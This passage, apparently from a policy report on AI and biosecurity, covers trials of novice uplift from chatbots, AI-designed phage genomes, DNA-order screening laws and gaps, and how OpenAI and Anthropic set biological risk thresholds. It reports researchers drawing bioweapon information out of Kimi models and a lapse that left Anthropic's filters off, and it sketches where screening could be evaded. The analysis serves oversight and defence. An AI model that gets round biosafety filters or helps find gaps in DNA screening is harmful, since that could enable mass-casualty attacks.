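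A large ratio can also reflect a low starting score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, while models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Across the study, Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than when people used them, which means that people ignored good answers, asked poor questions or talked themselves into bad answers.

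### How both results can be true

Both trials took place around the middle of 2025 and gave people much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the difference in results. Chance is not a very convincing explanation either. Hong and colleagues estimate at most a 2.62-fold gain in a typical laboratory task, while the range for the computer trial starts at 2.63. The ranges are for different outcomes in different people, so the lack of overlap is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea that LLMs help more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

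A written test ends with the answer, but in a laboratory someone then has to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know which facts are relevant. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar criticism of existing benchmarks, many of which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

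Scoring also affects whether a trial detects a gain in accuracy. A test gives credit for each correct answer, but a laboratory project can fail because of one mistake. Suppose a hypothetical project requires five decisions, and a novice gets each one right 10% of the time with the internet and 40% of the time with an LLM. The LLM group would be four times as accurate on a test of those decisions, but only about 1% of its members would get all five right. In a group of 77 people, probably one or none would finish the project, and almost certainly nobody in the internet group would. The two groups would look the same in a trial that counted only finished projects. This example treats the decisions as independent, which real ones are not.

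That reassurance may not last. In the earlier five-step example, doubling the chance of success at each step from 40% to 80% would let about a third of the group finish. Steady progress on a benchmark could therefore lead to a sudden jump in laboratory success, if novices were held back by the advice they had rather than by their manual skill.

Experienced biologists can also do more with the same advice because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. This may be why AI systems have helped trained researchers more clearly than novices. For example, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, ran a simple experiment to make a laboratory procedure more efficient. GPT-5 proposed changes over several rounds and analysed the results, but no novices carried out the laboratory work.

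*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is the most natural reading of the evidence from 2025 models. It means that benchmarks are better at ruling out risk than at establishing it. While models scored below experts, their scores were reassuring. Now that models score above experts, benchmarks can no longer rule out danger, as METR points out, but a high score does not establish that a novice could do the work.

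### Trials of attack plans since then

Two more recent studies again used written plans. Such plans are closer to the actual threat than a harmless exercise is, but nobody can test whether they would work.

Researchers in the earlier studies had no agreed rule for how much help counts as dangerous. Gupta and colleagues proposed a framework to address this in July 2026. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and they tested one of the company's models before its release. They recruited 527 people across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants in biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned an attack with the internet alone, another planned with the model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers test both whether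 the model helps people start a plan and whether it helps them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The model counted as giving "material uplift" only if at least one measure of plan quality improved by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. In biology, where 139 people took part, no measure met that standard, though experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better. Only the radiological scenario met the standard, and Amazon says it added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

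Fixing a rule in advance keeps a developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but this rule can miss some important changes. Several of its measures are probabilities, for which a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2% to 8%, the estimated risk would quadruple, but the increase would be too small to count. Other measures, such as the accuracy of the technical steps, might reflect the improvement. The probabilities are also experts' guesses about plans that nobody will carry out, a limitation the team calls irreducible.

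Reflection's trial for its Beam model was much smaller. According to the company's technical report, 20 people without a technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another model that anyone can download. An expert graded the plans. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

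*Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the sample was small, the difference was not statistically significant, the task covered one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is more than the trial can support. Without a group that had only the internet, the trial could compare the two models, which is relevant to the marginal risk of releasing Beam, but could not measure how much either one adds. For the wider danger, the person who scored 56 points may be more important than the median of zero, since an attack requires only one capable person. One result out of ten cannot show whether that score came from the model, talent or luck.

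### No laboratory trial with 2026 models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running such trials for more capable models, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as future work. The best evidence on practical uplift therefore comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

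Part of the reason is that trials are slow, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The METR post, whose author helped to run the trial, proposes repeating such studies about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmark scores mean what people think they mean. Even then, a new model would be in use for months before a trial tested it.

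After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted very slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had just seen their first forecasts turn out far too high, and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. If the reanalysis of the transcripts is right about how much of the failure came from bad advice, 7% looks low.

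Repeating the trial with novices would also leave out experts, who may gain the most in absolute terms. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts appeared to benefit more from GPT-4 than students did. In a 2026 trial of written plans, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with model access and 37% with the internet alone, although the graders found none of the plans fully workable. No published trial has tested experts in the laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. It may also matter more, because doubling an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds far more danger per person than raising a novice's from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though the novice's chance quadruples.

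## Virus genomes designed by AI, and the checks on ordering DNA

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes proteins, genes or whole genomes. In 2025 researchers in California reported using such tools to write complete virus genomes, some of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but biosecurity specialists treat the result as a warning, and many want stricter checks on companies that turn a sequence on a computer into physical DNA.

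### How a genome language model differs from a chatbot

A genome language model learns in much the same way as a chatbot. Developers train a chatbot to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of human writing. They train a genome language model to predict the next DNA letter in the genetic sequences of many organisms and viruses. Biologists write these sequences with four letters, one for each of DNA's chemical building blocks. Evolution has left patterns in the sequences, such as genes that tend to appear together, and a model that has learned these patterns can write new sequences with similar ones.

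Chatbots and genome language models are useful to different people. A chatbot can advise a beginner in plain language, while a genome language model produces a string of letters with no explanation. A novice could not tell a promising string from a useless one, and would not know how to make either into a virus.

General chatbots have improved largely through huge amounts of computing power and data, but Hindustan Times reports that a relatively lightweight model can design new phages if its developers train it on detailed biological data. Rules that apply only to the largest and most expensive AI models could therefore miss the design tools that matter most.

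### Sixteen working viruses from 302 designs

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team included Brian Hie, a chemical engineer, and Samuel King, a graduate student in bioengineering. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the first version of the study, which the team posted in September 2025 before peer review. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) announced a new paper on the work that August.

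The team chose as its model ΦX174, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome has fewer than 6,000 letters, compared with about three billion in the human genome. The AI models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers picked the ones that looked most viable. According to The Decoder, they had 302 designs made as DNA and exposed *E. coli* to them. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that multiplied and destroyed the bacteria.

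That is a success rate of about 5%. The rate for everything the models generated would probably have been lower, because the researchers had already discarded the designs that looked worst. Stanford University describes the 16 as exceptionally good killers chosen from a larger set. The Decoder and CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, describe them as the only designs that worked, which is the more cautious reading.

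Some of the 16 outperformed the natural virus, ΦX174. Particle.news' *AI Designs Functional Bacteriophage Genomes That Kill E. Coli* reports that the best one multiplied 16- to 65-fold in six hours, compared with 1.3- to 4-fold for ΦX174. A mixture of the new phages also killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. CAS reports that a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. Doctors could use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A California laboratory has since claimed to have given a patient an AI-made phage to treat such an infection, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

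This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score or an expert's opinion of a written plan, because the researchers built the viruses and tested them. But it covers only one small, well-studied type of phage in laboratory dishes.

### Why the step to human viruses is disputed

Scientific American warned that the work may pose immense danger to human health. The way a genome language model learns does not restrict it to phages, and the Evo models produced combinations of genes that nobody had seen in nature. If a similar model could do the same for a virus that infects people, an expert might be able to make a disease that nobody was immune to.

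According to Particle.news, the researchers say they left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution against this. A model that wasn't trained on such viruses should be worse at writing them. But Stanford has released Evo 2 free for anyone to download, and Hie acknowledges that bad actors could use modified versions.

Length is another obstacle. CAS points out that as a genome gets longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of the computing. As a simple model, suppose that a stretch of DNA as long as the ΦX174 genome has a one in twenty chance of working, and that a genome five times as long works only if all five of its stretches do. Each long design would then have about a one in three million chance of working. This barrier could also fall quickly. If better AI models raised the chance for each stretch to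 one in two, one long design in 32 would work. Real genomes do not divide into independent stretches, so these numbers illustrate the effect, but they are not predictions about any particular virus.

Testing would be harder too. A researcher can see within hours whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but lab dish tests can't establish whether a virus would spread from person to person, as it must to cause a pandemic. An attacker would therefore have little idea what a new design would do after release. Hie's list of open questions includes how to get more control over what the designs do and how to make them less like known genomes.

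Hie argues that existing pathogens are more dangerous than potential AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He also says that tools like Evo 2 give people an advantage against natural pandemics and better defences against man-made threats. He is probably right that an attacker today would find an existing pathogen easier to use. But his critics are concerned about how bad the worst attack could become once the tools improve, and that concern remains even if existing pathogens are easier to use today.

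CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. It judges that designing novel organisms easily is considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems, but perhaps closer than it seems. The phage result supports both parts of that judgement. Specialists needed hundreds of attempts to get 16 very small viruses, but a few years earlier no AI model could write a working genome at all.

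### More attackers or worse attacks

Expected deaths from attacks depend on how many people are able to attempt one, how likely they are to succeed, and how many people each successful attack kills. Chatbots may mainly increase the first two, while design tools may mainly increase the third by raising the worst harm an expert could do.

RAND (2026) divides the risks in a similar way. In a podcast interview, Steph Guerra, lead author on its August strategy for biosecurity in the AI era, says AI could lower the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon, help someone get around the controls on materials, or enable weapons that do not exist in nature.

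Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise, so people who already know the field well gain more from it than beginners do. The phage study fits this view. The Evo models supplied thousands of candidate sequences, but King had to work out which traits a viable genome should have, and the team needed a laboratory and the skill to test its choices.

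The chatbot trials fit less well, because novices made large gains on computer tasks. This suggests that AI can replace some expertise, at least when nobody has to handle a living culture.

If Lentzos is right, the danger lies mostly with trained scientists and states. This is only partly reassuring, because keeping dangerous advice from novices would do little to stop either. A scientist who wanted to cause an epidemic would already have a laboratory and legitimate reasons to order materials, and a government with a secret programme would have even greater resources.

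The distinction may also weaken as the tools merge. Guerra describes AI "co-scientists", agents that help researchers plan and carry out laboratory work. An agent that could run a design tool and explain the results in plain language would make the tool usable by people with less training, though they would still need someone to make the DNA.

### How suppliers screen orders

Researchers usually order long pieces of DNA from a synthesis company, which builds the sequence they send and ships it to them. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site.

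Synthesis screening is a set of checks on what a customer orders and who the customer is. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks for anything suspicious about the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The customer check matters because some people have good reasons to order worrying sequences, such as developing a vaccine.

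Supporters see screening DNA orders as a chokepoint, since a design has to be physically made before it can hurt anyone. Screening applies equally to a novice with a chatbot and an expert with a design tool, and it doesn't require agreement about which AI models are dangerous. But it covers only attacks that use synthetic DNA. It would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which worked with natural bacteria, or the 2001 letter attacks, which used anthrax apparently descended from a laboratory's existing stock.

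Comparing DNA orders with known threats is also less reliable for new designs. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that matching works when an order resembles a sequence already in the database, and that AI is helping scientists create sequences with less obvious relatives in nature. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Microsoft researchers found and then patched a screening weakness involving AI-altered proteins. CSIS concludes that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if novel organisms become easy to design, and warns that efforts to expand the lists could fall behind.

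Google DeepMind has proposed an additional check, a watermark called SynthID Bio. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, says DeepMind embeds the watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use it to recognise that a sequence came from a participating model. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and a missing watermark would prove little, because natural proteins and proteins from other models have none.

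### What the law requires

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began as a voluntary practice. A 2024 federal framework tied it to government research money, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's terms.

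Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screening systems with simulated attacks, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Benchtop synthesisers must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

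An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them is not legally required to do any screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

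Congress could close these gaps. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, as Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports. Two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

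The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but compliance is voluntary. Ministers were considering a law in August 2026, according to *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. One option was to amend existing legislation to make suppliers verify that their customers are legitimate and report suspicious requests to the authorities.

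The European Commission has proposed going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, noted in January that the Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill. A Commission proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it, which often takes more than a year. Of the three, therefore, only the United States had adopted its own enforceable screening requirement, which covered only part of the market and was still being phased in.

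### The cost of screening and the gaps in coverage

Screening DNA orders costs money, and false alarms delay legitimate research. Companies that skip it can charge less and deliver sooner. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that screening should therefore be mandatory. Many companies already find screening cheap enough to do voluntarily, and a mandate would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping it. It would also spread the cost of developing screening software over more users.

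AEI relies partly on a British cost-benefit analysis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published it in December 2025 and later presented it to the government at the science department's invitation. To illustrate the calculation, suppose that screening a whole country's orders cost $100 million a year and that a man-made pandemic would cost $5 trillion. Screening would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 50,000. These figures are invented, but AEI puts Covid-19's cost to the American economy alone in the trillions. Even a small reduction in risk would justify the expense, but nobody can measure whether screening achieves one.

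Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this "regulatory capture" among the main policy problems, along with deadlock in Congress and the limits of any one country's jurisdiction. AEI replies that uniform standards would prevent capture. That depends on the details of the standards, since a small company can easily use a free, standard screening tool but may struggle with a rule that requires a large compliance department.

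The more serious difficulty is that an American screening mandate would not cover many suppliers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to screen without a treaty, though this would work best for companies that want American customers. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the talks on AI between the United States and China, because it would be a small burden for both countries and neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

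Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims by 2030 to have more than 80% of suppliers and makers of benchtop machines screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time, but one who knew where the gaps were would never be stopped. The funder therefore also wants policies and company disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

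These gaps are less useful to an attacker when suppliers report the orders they refuse to the police, because each failed attempt could then end the plot instead of only delaying it. Aum's fear of traceable purchases suggests that even an imperfect check may deter a cautious group.

### RAND's layers of defence

RAND assumes that someone can get past any single safeguard, so its strategy combines nine measures. Hindustan Times groups them into four layers: restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. RAND designed the measures for events at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic. Guerra puts Covid's confirmed deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 70 million deaths, or just under 1% of humanity. She points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, which shows that a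 virus can kill on this scale but not that anyone could design one that would.

In practice, layers of checks would often fail together, so more attempts would get through than if the layers failed independently. Four independent layers that each stopped half of all attempts would let through only one in sixteen. But a trained insider might have approved access to AI tools, a good reason to order DNA and a workplace where nothing looked unusual. The first three layers might do little to stop that person, and the chance of being stopped would depend almost entirely on the fourth.

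Openly released models weaken access restrictions more than any other layer of protection. A company can vet the users of a model that runs on its own computers, but not the users of downloaded copies. Evo 2 is free to everyone, and Hie considers this essential to faster medical research. ChinaTalk adds that China's AI developers release more of their models openly, which makes safeguards inside the models harder to enforce. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends, among other measures, filters on what design tools accept and produce. Such filters would be most useful on tools that developers host themselves.

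Open release also has benefits. Most users of these tools are trying to cure diseases, and a university that cannot afford commercial access may depend on free tools. A compromise would be to release most tools openly and restrict only those trained on the most dangerous viruses. That would hardly hinder phage researchers, but developers everywhere would have to agree on which tools to restrict.

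The later layers do not depend on which AI model an attacker used. Suppliers can screen DNA from any source. The same 2026 paper recommends enforcing the existing controls on materials and equipment and developing better ways to trace an outbreak to whoever caused it. The prospect of being identified could deter a government, which has something to lose, but would have less effect on an apocalyptic group like Aum.

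To respond to an outbreak, health authorities have to notice it early. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, and suggests monitoring wastewater and sampling the air. It also warns that rules could slow medical research if they are too strict or permit a catastrophe if they are too weak.

### The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab

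In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work mainly on detection and response. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's text, calls it the first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation in the world. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its initial tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

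The UK government will provide £100 million for the lab. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, plus model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biological AI models and expertise. The lab is part of a wider £165 million initiative, whose other £65 million will pay for surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

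Two-thirds of the lab's possible £300 million would come as the companies' own services, valued by the companies. These credits can pay for analysing genetic data but not for sampling wastewater, running a clinical trial or building a vaccine factory. The lab will also depend on firms whose products are part of the risk it studies. This matters less for vaccine research than it would for judging whether those firms' models are safe. The AI Security Institute, a separate government body, tests models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports extra funding for the institute in the same announcement.

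It is less clear what the lab will do to prevent attacks. Hindustan Times says the lab is also meant to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text mentions preventing threats, but neither of the two initial tasks involves screening DNA orders or controlling access to design tools, and Eastern Eye noted that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident as well as an attack. They would work even if the attacker had used a freely downloaded model, but only once the pathogen was already spreading.

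## How AI developers define biological danger, and the suspicious use they have reported

AI developers try to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, which means acting before there is a pathogen to detect. They decide how strict to be using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have two thresholds for biology.

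### The levels set by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI defines its risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, rules the company wrote for itself. Under the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in biology if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a threat from start to finish without human intervention.

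For the High level, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools that people had in 2021. If it compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model reaching the High level.

OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was adding safeguards as a precaution.

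Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, and the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. One reason for concern is that advanced models might give beginners what Anthropic calls "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge" about unfamiliar laboratory work.

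A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the extremely specialised experts the team would otherwise need. CB-2 is harder to reach than OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can meet by enabling an expert without replacing one.

In the formula for expected deaths, each company's lower level mainly concerns how many people could attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed. The upper level mainly concerns how many people a successful attack could kill.

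### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same decision in July about the model's predecessor, Opus 5.

Several kinds of evidence go into such a decision. The cheapest is a set of automated tests, which a computer can run and mark. For its most advanced models Anthropic also runs tests with human experts and other participants. The biology tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included trials of whether the model helped people plan, long virology problems, and sessions in which experts tried to draw dangerous help out of the model. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model.)

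For CB-2, Anthropic looks for the rare expertise and judgement needed to develop a new weapon. No single score can show that a model has these. On one part of one test, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.1. But it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and it did badly at long, open-ended research tasks. A model can also make experts better without being able to replace one. In the trial of biologists with doctorates, they wrote better plans with a model, but no fully workable ones.

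This decision determines the safeguards. At CB-1, Anthropic adds classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block attempts to get help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm.

Anthropic has since published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and, in October, Haiku 5.5. It treats both models as CB-1 but not CB-2, and gives them only the narrower filters it used for Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to known weapons, so the difference in filters comes from Anthropic's estimate that Opus 5.5 is much better at the skills relevant to new weapons. Anthropic therefore adjusts its safeguards for models between the two thresholds, not only when a model crosses one.

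### Adding safeguards before there is proof

Anthropic had begun to act on suspicion even earlier than OpenAI. In May 2025, it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help.

The main argument for restricting a model before it is proven dangerous is that the proof would arrive long after the model's release. The only large laboratory trial with novices ran from June to August 2025, but its results did not appear until 2026, when developers had already released newer models. A mistaken restriction is also reversible, unlike an epidemic.

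The same trial, which tested Opus 4 among other models, suggests that the precaution may have been unnecessary. But the trial was too small to be conclusive, and Anthropic had to decide before it took place.

Precautionary filters sometimes block biologists with ordinary questions. Precaution also makes the labels easy to misread. "Treated as CB-1" means that Anthropic could not confidently say the model was below the CB-1 threshold, but readers often take it to mean that the company has watched novices make progress towards a weapon.

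With newer models, the doubt concerns the second threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public, had not crossed CB-2. But it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can no longer rule out that its models could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, filters that cover a wide range of biology.

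The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed. A wrong setting disabled both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from testers trying to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little, which outsiders can't check.

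One company's filters also matter less if another company's are weak. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, citing The Guardian, reports that researchers at an AI security firm got two of the Chinese Kimi models to give information about making biological weapons.

### Developers set and grade their own tests

Anthropic defines CB-2, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. It also earns money from the models it judges.

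Anthropic has already changed its definition, though it calls the change a clarification. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, finds that an earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new version, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The change appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May.

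The decision on Mythos 5 came less than two weeks later. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would be hard to place below the older threshold, at least as ConductAtlas summarises it, but can still fall below the newer one. "Not CB-2" in June is therefore a weaker assurance than it would have been under the earlier version, though this does not establish that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model.

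The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it is reasonable to treat the replacement of scarce experts as the main scenario, but he worries about considering only that one. He says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, the developer would move the line. Moving it is sometimes sensible, since nobody could foresee in 2023 exactly which abilities would turn out to be dangerous. But a threshold that the developer can move after seeing the result is more a statement of current opinion than a commitment.

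Anthropic is also running out of useful tests. *Section 2*, from the same notes as the CB-1 definition, describes how Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its tests, so the company had to rely on judgement. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out how much that decision depended on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Tests with people can capture more of what an expert does, but they are slow, involve few participants and are hard for others to repeat.

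In the companies' defence, they can test a model before release and with its safeguards removed, which few outsiders can do. Anthropic has also published information that counts against it, including the lapse in its filters and the sentence about well-resourced attackers. This is some evidence of candour, but a candid developer can still misjudge how dangerous its model is.

Consultation between AI companies and federal officials is voluntary in the United States, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants independent evaluations to be mandatory before new models are released.

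### What California's SB 53 covers, and where pulses fit

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to publish their reasons when they materially change that policy. Developers still choose their own thresholds and tests, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking its own published rules.

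SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
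- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below a global catastrophe. RAND's biosecurity strategy targets events that would kill roughly 70 million people, more than a million times SB 53's figure. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, which made thousands of people ill, would probably have met SB 53's casualty test if an AI model had given expert-level help. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 ill, would not have met it. OpenAI's framework falls between SB 53 and RAND, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

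The lists of weapons also differ. The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds described above cover biological and chemical weapons, and SB 53 adds radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions radiological and nuclear weapons only as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for them.

None of the three mentions electromagnetic pulses. SB 53 would cover a high-altitude pulse indirectly, because producing one takes a nuclear weapon and expert-level help in making that weapon would count. The law does not list devices that produce a pulse without a nuclear explosion. A blackout caused by hacking could count, but only if an AI system carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight or had escaped control. AI developers therefore have no separate threshold for a national blackout and treat it as a possible result of other dangers.

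One of the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved high-power microwave equipment, which can disable electronics at short range and is the closest thing to a pulse weapon in those cases. A user in China who claimed to lead a small defence intelligence team used Claude to gather public information about foreign microwave weapons, including one for stopping drone swarms, and about the companies that supply the parts. Anthropic classed this as intelligence work on conventional weapons. The user's aim was partly to counter the foreign equipment, and Anthropic did not report any attempt to build a weapon that could affect a power grid.

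### Five cases of worrying research with Claude

The same September report described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

| Subject | What Anthropic reports | What nobody outside knows | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes | A grant application for work that would make the virus more harmful, at a military research institute | Whether the aim was vaccines, weapons or both | Filters blocked the application; Claude later edited some of the research documents |
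| Bird flu | Several weeks of planning for experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Whether the experiments went ahead | Older models helped with reading, planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | A grant application to study genes that disable the immune response | Whether anyone would use the results to strengthen a virus | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
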